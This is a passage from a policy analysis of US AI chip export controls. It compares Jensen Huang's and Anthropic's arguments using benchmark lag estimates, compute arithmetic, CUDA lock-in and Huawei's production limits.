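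A company that cared only about its business would also have objected to the June order, so the objection is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives. Its response to a narrower order would be stronger evidence, for example if the order let Anthropic sell Fable only after expensive checks to keep Chinese companies from using it.

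## Huang's claim that Chinese rivals are close behind

Jensen Huang often says that China is nearly level with America in AI despite the export controls. He has said this about researchers, chips and AI in general, but China is much closer in some of these than in others.

### What Huang has said, and about what

At the Computex trade show in Taipei in May 2025, Huang called the controls a failure. *Jensen Huang blasts U.S. curbs on the sale of Nvidia chips* (Dyos, 2025) quotes him as saying that China had 50% of the world's AI researchers and was "incredibly good at software". The figure is roughly plausible, as China produced 41% of top AI papers according to Stanford's 2026 AI Index (summarised in Caixin Global, 2026). But the index also lists 50 AI models from the United States and only 30 from China.

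If half the world's AI researchers are in China and its best models still trail, something other than the number of researchers is probably holding them back. Compute is the obvious candidate, so this remark helps Amodei's argument more than Huang's. (American labs could still employ more of the very best researchers, which a head count wouldn't show.)

In November 2025, Huang told the Financial Times that "China is going to win the AI race". The American Bazaar reports that he blamed Western "cynicism" and excessive regulation, and contrasted them with the energy subsidies China gives developers who use Chinese chips. Several hours later, Nvidia issued a softer statement in which he said China was "nanoseconds behind America in AI" and that America had to win by "racing ahead and winning developers worldwide".

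Huang's first remark was a forecast based on energy and regulation. Cheap electricity helps AI developers mainly by making compute cheaper, so the forecast assumes that compute matters. His second remark was about the present, but he didn't specify whether he meant models, chips or something else. His advice was about the developers who build applications on Nvidia's chips. He wanted to sell chips to China both before and after the correction, so his view of the policy doesn't seem to depend much on how close China is.

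Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’* (2026) describes a May 2026 interview in which the host suggested that blocking all chip sales to China would merely speed up the growth of companies like Huawei. Huang agreed, saying that China "obviously has all the chips they need" and that this was why it didn't need Nvidia's. He may partly have been explaining poor sales, since few of the H200s licensed for China had arrived.

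But in his written statement to the Senate in December, Huang said he knew that China, like every other global power, "wants access to the most sophisticated AI chips".

### China is not close in chips

The chip gap is large by most measures. Chhabra puts it at about fourfold in the quality of the best chips, and Nvidia was expected to produce more than 25 times as much compute as Huawei in 2026. The heads of China's leading labs also say they don't have enough chips, which weakens a reply Huang could make, that a country can have enough without having the best ones or the most.

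Kimi K3, the Moonshot model that was the strongest sign in 2026 that China had caught up, also seems to depend on American hardware. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations reports a White House statement that Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand. He adds that K3 is too large for an ordinary computer and has to run on advanced data-centre chips, nearly all of which come from American companies. McGuire wants to cut China off from American compute, and the White House allegation is hard to check. If it's true, K3 shows that China still needs Nvidia's chips, even though it is also the best evidence that Chinese models are close behind.

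### How far behind the models are

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the frontier of this index was American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by 7 months on average, with a range of 4 to 14.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests. Both organisations use a method borrowed from school exams, called item response theory. In CAISI's version, each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

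1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A computer finds the model abilities and test difficulties that best fit the results. This puts models on one scale even if they haven't all taken the same tests.

CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, a score of 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a score of 1,260. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

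CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found a somewhat smaller lag two months later. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched an American model from December overall and one from February at hacking.

The most careful public calculation of Kimi K3's lag is in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026). K3 had no official ECI score the day after its release, so scaling01 computed a preliminary one from the available test results. That score fell between those of two OpenAI models released about four and five months before K3. In the same post, scaling01 also calculated the lag on the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. That index gives more weight to everyday office and coding tasks.

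| Chinese model | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Best models, 2023–2025 | ECI | 7 months (range 4–14) |
| DeepSeek V4, April 2026 | US government's | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4, April 2026 | DeepSeek's own selection | 2 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | US government's | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | US government's, hacking only | 4 months |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | ECI (preliminary) | 4–5 months |
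| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Intelligence Index | 1–2 months |

If we exclude the Intelligence Index and the tests DeepSeek chose for itself, six months is a reasonable middle estimate of Chinese models' lag in mid-2026. McGuire estimates six to eight months. The lag may have grown since then. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and the crackdown on distillation might leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

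Huang is therefore right that Chinese models are fairly close, although "nanoseconds" is a wild exaggeration. People who disagree with him about policy also accept that the gap is small. The November joint report by the House's Homeland Security and China committees cites the "near-frontier performance" of Chinese models as a reason to act against them.

AI also changes more in six months than most industries do. Scaling01 estimates that the length of software tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take a person, doubles about every four months. At that rate, a model six months ahead can handle tasks nearly three times as long.

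### Why tests can make the lag look too small

Developers choose which results to publish. DeepSeek reported tests on which V4 roughly matched two-month-old American models, while CAISI had committed to its tests before it saw any results. In the 35 comparisons Moonshot published for Kimi K3, the model beat Anthropic's Fable 5 in 12 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 19. But scaling01 points out that the list had no tests of hacking, biology or serious mathematics. When Epoch AI tested K3 on very hard mathematics problems, K3 did worse than an OpenAI model seven months older.

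Easy tests also hide differences. V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one of CAISI's mathematics tests, but on CAISI's private test of translating software between programming languages, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 44%. So we can't learn much from statements like the one in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that the gap is around 3%, the lowest on record. The Stanford report's 2.7% has the same problem. A gap of 3% could amount to a few weeks or most of a year, depending on how fast scores on the test were rising.

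Developers can train models to do well on public tests, sometimes without meaning to, because the questions and answers are on the internet. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) based most of its Intelligence Index on private questions or answers for the first time. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one grew from 3 points to 12, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 46. This suggests that the old index made Chinese models look better than they were. It isn't proof, because the new version also dropped several tests and added harder ones, which tend to spread out scores.

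The size of the lag also depends on when it is measured. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) ranked K3 third with 57 points and had the top three models within three points of one another. Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) the day after K3's release, when the lag is smallest. The lag then grows until the next strong Chinese model comes out.

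### Unreleased American models

American labs don't release all their best models to the public. In April, Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners. Scaling01 estimated its ECI score at 161, against 155.5 for K3 three months later.

Leaving Mythos out has little effect on the usual measure of lag, which is how long ago an American model first reached the Chinese model's level. K3 was about as good as American models from early 2026, and that date stays the same even though Mythos is much better.

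The lag can also be measured by how long Chinese developers will take to match the best American model. This estimate depends heavily on Mythos. Scaling01 extended the trend in Chinese models' scores and found that they would reach Mythos's score of 161 in March 2027, eleven months after Mythos. If Moonshot's own faster trend continues, it would get there in late December 2026, eight to nine months after Mythos. These forecasts are very uncertain, and Zhipu's model reportedly took only five months to become comparable to Mythos at building cyberattacks.

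Comparing release dates can also understate the American lead, because labs may use their models internally before releasing them. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos by 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it. If American labs wait six weeks and Moonshot releases its models within days of finishing them, China's actual lag is about six weeks longer than the gap between release dates. Scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing in America adds about a month.

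### Why tests can make the lag look too large

The choice of tests can work against Chinese models too. CAISI gives a fifth of the weight in its DeepSeek evaluation to hacking, where Chinese models have generally been weaker, though hacking ability matters little to a customer who wants help writing a web page. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company's network. K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In another test, K3 failed to run its own code on the target in any of 41 attempts, while the best American models succeeded in about 20 on average.

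The ranking can change within months, even at hacking. In October the Korean journalist 박 (2026) reported in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* that a newer DeepSeek model had come second overall on Artificial Analysis' cybersecurity index.

Outsiders may also fail to get the best performance out of an unfamiliar model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that its developer recommends. CAISI used the prompt and checked that it could reproduce some of the developer's own results, so this probably didn't distort its findings much. Less careful testers might have missed the prompt.

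The government testers also turned off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities. That makes sense for judging which country has the more capable models, but ordinary customers get versions that refuse more requests. These lags also don't account for price. V4 was cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of the seven tests where CAISI could compare costs.

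### What the lag means in compute

Running the earlier calculation in reverse converts a lag in months into a gap in effective compute. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year and the follower is L months behind, the leader has

g^(L/12)

times as much effective compute. Suppose g is 12 and the lag is 7 months. The gap is then 12^(7/12), or about 4.3. If the leader also has 10 times as much physical compute, the follower must be making up a factor of 10 / 4.3, or about 2.3, through better methods or copying.

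Those numbers are only illustrative, and published estimates of g vary a lot. The earlier calculation used tenfold and twentyfold growth a year. Replacing Amodei's fourfold efficiency gains with Ho's best guess of tenfold would raise the twentyfold figure to fiftyfold.

| Lag | g = 10 | g = 20 | g = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months (Kimi K3) | 2.6 | 3.5 | 5.1 |
| 7 months (average to 2025) | 3.8 | 5.7 | 9.8 |
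| 8 months (DeepSeek V4) | 4.6 | 7.4 | 13.6 |

So Huang can say that China is only months behind and Amodei can say that America is far ahead while both describe the same gap. At these growth rates, a seven-month lead corresponds to four to ten times as much effective compute.

In early 2026, the United States as a whole had about five times as much physical compute as China. Set against that gap, the table's combination of a five-month lag and tenfold growth would mean that Chinese developers were making up a factor of 1.9 through better methods or copying. An eight-month lag and fiftyfold growth would mean that American developers used compute better, by a factor of 2.7. The national figures therefore don't show which side had the better methods, or by how much.

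Comparing individual models gives a clearer answer, but the numbers are shaky. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5, about 16 times the 4.2 × 10²⁴ that Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, its best model of late 2025. K2 Thinking's ECI score roughly matched that of a Google model released seven months earlier. Based on the middle row of the table, this means Moonshot was making up a factor of between 1.6 and 4.1.

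The true factor may be higher, because the training compute of the best models hasn't always grown fivefold a year. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5 used only about three times as much compute as GPT-4, which came out nearly two and a half years earlier, so compute grew by a factor of about 1.6 a year. With Amodei's fourfold gains, g would be about 6.5, and Moonshot would have been making up a factor of about 5.

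These figures are quite uncertain. Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 estimate speculative. Compute also doesn't determine a model's ability by itself, and some American developers use it much less efficiently than OpenAI. Epoch AI's compute estimate for xAI's Grok 4, also speculative, is about 120 times the figure for K2 Thinking, yet Grok 4 scored only slightly higher.

Part of Moonshot's factor presumably came from distillation and published American research, and part from its engineers' skill. The calculation can't separate them.

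### Closeness as an argument for selling chips

Suppose Chinese labs are only seven months behind with a fifth of the compute, and effective compute grows tenfold a year. Then they get about 1.3 times as much out of each chip as American labs do, and with equal compute they would be slightly ahead. In that case, Huang's claim would not show that the controls have failed or that America might as well sell the chips.

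The more efficiently Chinese developers use chips, the more they could achieve with additional ones. This is a good reason not to sell them more if the goal is to keep the United States ahead. The argument weakens to the extent that Chinese labs' apparent efficiency comes from copying American models, because copying stops helping as they approach the frontier.

Huang's best response is that China will get the chips anyway, from smugglers or from Huawei. That may be right, but it is a claim about Chinese chip supply and doesn't depend on how good Chinese models are now.

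### Having enough chips and wanting $50 billion more

Huang has called China a $50 billion market for AI chips, but he has also said that China has all the chips it needs. These statements seem inconsistent, since a country with enough chips shouldn't want to spend $50 billion on more. Hendrix records that Senator Warren accused Huang at the December hearing of lying repeatedly to justify his sales to China.

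Huang's remarks are defensible. Fox Business also quotes him as saying in the May interview that China has "more than ample" technology for national security purposes. China's armed forces probably need only a small share of the country's chips, and Huawei can supply that share whatever Washington does. The $50 billion would come mostly from companies like Alibaba and ByteDance, which serve hundreds of millions of customers. Even if Huawei already supplies these companies and they could manage with its chips, they might still buy Nvidia's because Nvidia's are better.

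This removes the contradiction but somewhat weakens Huang's argument. Anthropic worries mostly about frontier models, which commercial labs build, and China's government can use those models whether or not its army buys any chips. The joint House report has an annex on Zhipu and the Chinese military's cyberspace force. If Alibaba and Zhipu want Nvidia's chips because they are better than Huawei's, selling them those chips will improve Chinese AI.

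The size of the market suggests how large the effect could be. At the prices in the Supermicro smuggling case, $50 billion would buy servers with about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, roughly as much compute as Chinese developers had in total in early 2026. Nvidia wouldn't win the whole market, its prices have changed, and some of its chips would replace Huawei's. But even half that many chips would increase Chinese developers' compute by 50%, which is worth about two months of progress by the earlier calculation, a substantial part of a six-month lag.

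So it is difficult for Huang to defend both the claim that the sales would be large and the claim that they would hardly affect Chinese AI. His statement to the Senate that China wants the most sophisticated chips fits the first claim much better.

### Whether the labs contradict themselves too

American labs face a similar temptation, because they want customers to think their models are far better than cheaper Chinese ones and lawmakers to think America's lead is in danger. When Kimi K3 came out, Axios reported that it cost 40% less than Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and ranked above it in a broad comparison of text answers. Anthropic would like customers to believe such rankings miss something important.

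According to Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026), Amodei said in Davos in January 2026 that the United States was "many years ahead of China" in its ability to make chips, and in the same interview called the decision to sell them "crazy". At first, it may seem odd to worry about some sales if the lead is so large.

But Amodei's remarks are easier to reconcile than Huang's. The lead he described as many years is in making chips, while the one he fears losing is a lead of months in models. Similarly, a country can be many years ahead in building fighter jets and still lose its advantage in the air by selling them.

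His statement of July 2026 is a little harder to defend. He wrote that China couldn't build more powerful models than America's without American chips, but also that distillation could bring it within a few months of America. Both claims can be true, but together they suggest that Chinese labs will keep following closely and never overtake. That is less alarming than his comparison with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea implies. He could answer that a lead of a few months is too short to be safe.

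Labs can also give each audience a different impression without saying anything false. On 26 October 2026, a lab could have told lawmakers that the best Chinese model was 3 points behind on a leading index, and a day later told customers that the gap was 12 points. It could choose CAISI's tests for one audience and DeepSeek's for the other.

Unreleased models give the labs even more freedom in how they present the gap, because outsiders don't know how good those models are. Scaling01 suspects that K3 seemed to catch up partly because OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their strongest models while the release rules were uncertain. A lab doing this can let lawmakers worry that the gap is small when it knows the gap is larger. Publishing the date each model was first used inside the company would make this harder, and Anthropic has already published that date for Mythos Preview.

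## Huang's claim that export controls strengthen Chinese chipmakers

Huang's case for selling chips to China depends more on who makes the chips that Chinese models run on than on how good those models are. On his 2025 earnings call, he argued that protecting Chinese chipmakers from American competitors "only strengthens them abroad" and leaves America weaker, according to ABC News. He warned House members on 1 December 2026 that restrictions could give Huawei a protected home market in which to expand its scale, technologies and standards, EconoTimes reports.

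The full argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The controls take Nvidia out of the Chinese market.
2. Chinese customers buy from Huawei instead, and their orders pay for better chips.
3. Huawei becomes good enough to sell its chips around the world.
4. Developers stop writing software for Nvidia's chips and write it for Huawei's.
5. America therefore loses a lead that rested on the rest of the world building on its technology.

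Huang and Amodei want to protect different kinds of lead. Amodei cares about who has the most capable models, which depends on compute and know-how. For Huang, the lasting advantage is that the world's developers rely on American chips and software. That is why the first principle in his statement to the Senate was to have the world's AI infrastructure built on American technology. On this view, a Chinese model as good as Claude does America little harm if it runs on Nvidia's chips, but a good Huawei chip is a serious loss even if the models that run on it are mediocre.

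The theory also implies that America should sell China very good chips, because weak ones leave Huawei room to compete. Huang seems to accept this. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) reports that he said selling Blackwells to China would be good for America. The chairmen want tighter controls and chose which passages to highlight, but the answer follows from his argument. He can reconcile it with his principle that America should get the best chips first, since Nvidia has designed a newer generation, Rubin.

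### How CUDA ties developers to Nvidia

Nvidia released CUDA in 2007 as a set of programming tools for using graphics chips for general calculation. Most AI researchers never write CUDA code. They describe a model in a framework such as PyTorch with short commands, such as one to multiply two tables of numbers. The framework runs each operation using a small program called a kernel, which divides the work among the chip's thousands of processing units and moves numbers in and out of memory at the right moments. A well-tuned kernel can be many times faster than a simple one on the same chip. Nvidia and outside programmers have spent nearly twenty years tuning kernels and the software that lets thousands of chips exchange results during training.

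Those kernels don't run on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei has an equivalent to CUDA, called CANN, but a developer who switches may find that an operation is missing, runs slowly or gives slightly different results. Small numerical errors can ruin a training run. Engineers already know Nvidia's tools, and people who invent new methods usually publish code for Nvidia's chips first, so each additional user makes the platform more useful to the others.

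Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on Nvidia's chips, and that Huawei could supply the same computing power for $900 million, but adapting the company's software would cost $300 million. The switch would take three years to pay for itself, so the company will probably stay with Nvidia. If export controls make Nvidia's chips unavailable, the company has to pay the $300 million and switch to Huawei. When Nvidia can sell to it again, Nvidia must win it back from a cheaper supplier whose chips now run all its software. Even temporary controls can therefore do Nvidia lasting damage, which is the most persuasive part of Huang's argument.

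The largest developers depend less on CUDA. Google trains its Gemini models on chips it designs itself, and Anthropic uses chips from Google and Amazon as well as Nvidia's. A lab that spends billions on hardware can afford engineers to adapt its software. *Huawei's Big Bets on Becoming Nvidia* (Zhou, 2026) summarises a talk to new graduates by Guo Ping, the chairman of Huawei's supervisory board, who said that AI is changing so quickly that it may weaken CUDA's advantage. Guo was trying to inspire new employees, but AI models that write code do make it cheaper to adapt software to a new chip. That will weaken Nvidia's position whether or not the company sells to China.

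### Nvidia's share of the Chinese market

In May 2025 Huang said that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market had fallen to 50%, from nearly 95% at the start of the Biden administration (Arab News, *Nvidia CEO Huang says US AI chip export controls a ‘failure’*, 2025). He later told an American policy group in an interview that "we have now dropped to zero" and that the policy had "already largely backfired" (Tom's Hardware, *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China*). According to the same article, the research firm Bernstein estimated the share at 66% in 2024 and expected it to fall to about 8%.

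Huang's figure of zero may have been right when he gave it, but in the quarter that ended in October 2026 Nvidia shipped China $2.4 billion of products from its Hopper family, which includes the H200, according to Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026). If the Chinese market is worth $50 billion a year, as Huang says, those shipments were nearly a fifth of the market for that quarter. After halting the shipments in November, Nvidia forecast no data-centre computing revenue from China for the following quarter.

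These figures count only Nvidia's direct sales. ChinaTalk estimates that about two-thirds of the compute available to Chinese developers in early 2026 came from foreign chips, most of them smuggled or rented abroad. Most of these foreign chips were Nvidia's and ran its CUDA software, so Nvidia had kept most of its Chinese users despite losing most of its sales there. The remote-access rule of November 2026 might push those users away from CUDA more than the earlier controls did.

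Chinese officials also contributed to the lost sales. In August 2025, weeks after the Trump administration promised licences for the H20, they urged companies not to buy it, citing security risks. According to EconoTimes, Nvidia told investors that Chinese restrictions had also prevented it from selling all the H200s its licences covered, and it took a $0.4 billion charge. Feith suggested to the Senate that some officials in Beijing wanted to force Chinese labs to rely on Huawei, while others were holding out for Blackwells or already had better chips through smuggling and remote access.

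This is awkward for Huang, because it suggests that Nvidia would have lost much of the market even without American controls. It's also a little awkward for Amodei, because a government that believed its labs would fall behind without American chips would be unlikely to turn them away, unless it cared more about its chip industry in ten years than about its models in two years.

### What Huawei can make

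Huang has called the assumption that China can't make AI chips "clearly wrong", according to Brussels Report. He is right, and Chinese companies are taking over the market share Nvidia has lost. In *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, Deng (2026) reported in June that Huawei and Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, were set to dominate China's market for AI servers. Analysts quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect a more complete takeover. But China is badly short of chips, so Huawei could hold a large share of the market without meeting demand.

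Feith cited an IFP estimate that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, against 6.89 million for American companies. The B300 is a Blackwell chip that calculates about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so Huawei's output would equal roughly 155,000 to 400,000 H100s. By the earlier calculation, half of a $50 billion market would bring China the equivalent of about 1.4 million H100s from Nvidia. Even if the controls were responsible for every chip Huawei made in 2026, those chips would replace less than a third of that amount. IFP opposes chip exports and may have underestimated Huawei's output, but doubling its upper figure would still replace only a little over half.

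The controls could still increase China's annual chip supply later. Suppose they have put Huawei two years ahead of where it would otherwise be, and its output doubles every year. It would then make 400,000 H100 equivalents this year instead of 100,000. The extra 300,000 would also double each year, reaching 1.2 million in two years and 2.4 million in three. If the sales Nvidia gives up stay at 1.4 million a year, the extra output would exceed them in the third year, but if those lost sales also double every year, it would never catch up.

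The second assumption seems closer to the truth, because Nvidia's chips are improving quickly. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei can't catch up. Feith uses figures from this work to show that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. McGuire also points out that fear of competition from Huawei helped persuade the Trump administration to allow H200 sales, so Huang's argument has already influenced policy.

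Huawei may yet beat these forecasts. At its annual conference in September 2026, it moved the training version of its next Ascend chip forward by nine months. But *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company also admitted it couldn't make enough chips to meet demand. This is a problem for the second premise, because a company that already has more orders than it can fill gains little in the short run from more.

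Huawei's main difficulties are in manufacturing. Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon with light, and the finest circuits require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. The Netherlands, in coordination with the United States, has kept these machines out of China since 2019. Chinese factories instead use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and expose the same layer several times, which is slower and ruins more chips. Huawei has sometimes got around the limits. SemiAnalysis' *Fab Whack-A-Mole* describes how Huawei exploited weak customer checks at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips.

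Huawei also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. No Chinese company was making HBM in volume by late November 2026, according to *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026). Huawei was shipping its own HBM but did not say who made it.

Huang's argument applies only to controls on finished chips, which give Huawei customers. Controls on chipmaking machines and memory limit what Huawei can sell, so someone could accept his argument and still want much stricter limits on equipment. The chip industry partly agrees about equipment. In *Written Testimony of Mike Flynn* (2026), the trade association that represents Nvidia and other technology companies complained that China makes AI chips with DUV machines bought legally from American allies, and asked for controls that bind those allies as well.

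### Whether developers are leaving Nvidia

Chinese developers are switching to domestic chips more readily for running models than for training them. Running a finished model may take only a few chips at a time, and a fault in one server needn't affect the others. In June 2026, China Mobile and Huawei tested a system on a live telecom network. The system used Ascend chips to handle long inputs, a task that suits Nvidia's H200 well.

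Training is harder to move to Chinese chips. Chen Jing, of a Chinese technology research institute, told Global Times that thousands or tens of thousands of chips must work together reliably for months to train a flagship model. Global Times is a state newspaper with an incentive to praise Chinese chips, so its caution about training is more credible than its enthusiasm about their other uses. DeepSeek reportedly tried to train a model on Huawei's chips in 2025, ran into persistent faults and went back to Nvidia's. If the White House is right that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on American chips in Thailand, the best Chinese model of mid-2026 wasn't trained on Huawei's chips either.

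A protected market may still help Huawei improve its software, because customers who can't buy anything else will put up with unreliable software, report its faults and write the missing kernels themselves. Huawei wants Ascend chips to be able to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026). It can hardly achieve that without many such customers. Chen expects China's existing H20s and H200s to keep current services going for another six to twelve months. Labs without access to new Nvidia chips will face a harder test in 2027, when they need larger training clusters.

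### Huawei's chips and Chinese models abroad

Huawei's foreign sales of AI chips appear to have been small. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national project that would use 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, and her office withdrew the announcement the next day. That month, the US Commerce Department warned companies around the world that using Ascend chips might violate American export rules. Weak foreign demand may therefore reflect American pressure as well as the quality of the chips. Huawei also has few chips to export because it can't meet demand in China.

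Flynn warned the Senate that foreign competitors can take over markets that American companies lose, and said that sales abroad pay for research in the United States. This is a serious concern for American makers of chipmaking equipment, who have Dutch and Japanese rivals, but less so for Nvidia. As long as demand for Nvidia's chips exceeds what its suppliers can produce, a chip that isn't sold in Shanghai is sold in Texas or Paris, and the number of Nvidia chips in use stays the same.

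Chinese technology can also spread abroad without Huawei. According to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026), China faces constraints largely because of US export controls, and has responded by concentrating on cheap models close to the frontier and getting people to use them. Those models can run on Nvidia's chips. Huang would see a data centre in Jakarta running Alibaba's Qwen on Nvidia hardware as a success, but Anthropic would see it as a failure.

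Feith therefore objects to measuring America's success by its share of China's chip market. In his view, American technology also includes cloud services, models and applications, and selling chips to Chinese companies could help them compete with those products in other countries. Even if Huang is right that leading in AI means having the world depend on American technology, selling more chips might make it depend less on American models.

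### What China would have done anyway

China decided to make its own chips long before October 2022. It set up a national investment fund for the chip industry in 2014. Its Made in China 2025 plan, released in 2015, aimed to reduce reliance on foreign technology across ten sectors. Huawei announced its first Ascend chips in 2018, the year before the United States restricted Huawei's purchases.

Feith made a similar argument to the Senate. He said controls can't be what drives China towards self-sufficiency, because it had built or come to dominate industries such as high-speed rail, solar panels, batteries and drones without comparable American controls. But these examples also show that China often succeeds, which makes Huawei more threatening. Feith also said that loosening the controls would subsidise Chinese chipmaking. It is hard to see how, because Huawei would lose customers to Nvidia.

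The controls may have sped up Beijing's plans for domestic chips even though those plans came first. Before 2022, a Chinese lab that chose Ascend chips got a worse product and more engineering work, whatever Beijing wanted. Afterwards, using domestic chips served both the lab's commercial interests and the government's plans. Huang said that the controls gave Chinese companies "the spirit, the energy and the government support" to speed up, according to Arab News. Some people who see value in the controls partly agree. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress that China was racing to build an entire domestic supply chain, but that the controls "have bought us some time", according to the Coalition for Prosperous America's *In Hearing, Congress Says China Stealing American AI Models*.

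No published study seems to estimate how much the controls have sped up China's AI chips. The closest evidence may come from the Napoleonic Wars, when a blockade protected cotton spinners in some French regions from British competition more than in others. In 2018 the economist Réka Juhász reported that the better-protected regions adopted more mechanised spinning, and that the difference lasted for decades after trade resumed. So losing a better foreign supplier, even temporarily, can create a lasting industry. The comparison is limited, though, because French spinners could get the machines they needed, while Chinese chipmakers still can't buy EUV machines.

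Resuming sales might not restore China's dependence either. A supplier's country gains influence from dependence mainly because it can cut off the supply, and the United States did so in 2022, 2023 and April 2025. Huo Jianguo, a Chinese trade expert, told Global Times of the controls that Washington "eases them for a while, then revokes the licenses". A buyer who expects this will keep Huawei as a second supplier even when Nvidia's chips are better. If Huang is right that the controls taught China to distrust American chips, part of the damage is permanent, and that part is no longer a reason to resume sales.

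### Did scarcity make Chinese developers efficient?

Supporters of Huang's position often add that scarcity has made Chinese developers more efficient, usually citing DeepSeek's V3. The CSIS analyst Gregory Allen told Congress that DeepSeek reported using 2,788,000 H800 GPU hours to train V3, which would cost about $5.6 million at $2 an hour. He saw some merit in the view that such efficiency shows the controls failed to restrain China's AI sector, but he rejected the idea that DeepSeek had proved large numbers of advanced chips unnecessary.

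DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia's H800s, so the model doesn't show what a lab can do without Nvidia. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark (2025) told Congress that DeepSeek had probably obtained the chips before the October 2023 rules took effect, when Nvidia could still sell them. To make up for the H800's restricted data exchange, DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that kept the chips calculating while data was in transit. The controls did prompt this know-how, but the engineers developed it on Nvidia's chips, so it gave them no reason to leave Nvidia's platform.

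If scarcity has made Chinese labs much more efficient, know-how can replace a lot of compute, and developers can produce more know-how when they have to. That would count against Amodei's view that China can't overtake America without American chips, but it wouldn't help Huang's case much. A lab that can manage with few American chips doesn't depend on them, so selling it more would give America little influence over it. The lab would also get more out of any chips Nvidia sold it.

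### The lesson of 5G

Huang told House members that America must not repeat "the same mistake we made with 5G" by ceding AI infrastructure to China. Huawei became the largest supplier of equipment for 5G, the current generation of mobile networks, and no major American company makes complete 5G radio networks. Huang sees this as the result of leaving a market to rivals.

But export controls didn't cause the American decline in telecoms. Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, and Motorola sold most of its network business to a European company in 2011, while Huawei could still buy American parts freely. Washington didn't restrict Huawei's purchases until 2019, when Huawei already led the market.

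Later events are better evidence for Huang's claim. The Washington think tank ITIF (2025) argues that American restrictions led Huawei to develop its own chips and operating system and to buy equipment from other countries. Huawei still had 34% of the world market for telecom equipment in 2024. But the restrictions hurt its other businesses. Its revenue fell by more than a quarter in 2021, and it took about three years to release another 5G phone.

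The same history can be read as a warning against supplying a rival, since Huawei used American components in equipment that competed with Western companies' products. This reading fits Chhabra's position better. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, he distinguishes the race to build the best models from the race to spread a country's AI around the world, and says Anthropic supports export controls because of both. On this reading, today's equivalent of Huawei's early networks would be an Alibaba data centre full of Nvidia chips that takes customers from American cloud companies.

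Amodei thinks telecoms are a poor comparison. At Davos in January 2026, he suggested that spreading American chips around the world might make sense if AI were like telecoms, but said AI was far more significant. His remark about selling nuclear weapons to North Korea makes the same point, since gaining market share would be a bad reason to sell them.

Here too, much depends on how fast AI changes national power. Huang's concern about who supplies the world's developers in 2040 is reasonable if that change takes decades. But if it takes a few years, keeping Chinese programmers on CUDA would do little to make up for having helped China develop powerful AI sooner.

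## What each company gains or loses from the controls

If Huawei became a major supplier of AI chips outside China, Nvidia would lose customers whether or not America lost any influence. Huang's argument about the national interest therefore also matches Nvidia's commercial interest. Anthropic's argument matches its own interests too, since the controls hold back some of its competitors.

### What the controls have cost Nvidia

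Nvidia's clearest cost came from the H20 licence requirement of April 2025, because buyers outside China could get better chips than the H20. Nvidia first expected to lose $5.5 billion on unsold chips and on supplies it had promised to buy, according to *Nvidia's CEO Jensen Huang warns of a 'tremendous loss'* (Lim, 2025). The final charge was $4.5 billion. Huang's $50 billion figure for the Chinese market, in the same article, was a forecast for "the next couple or three years".

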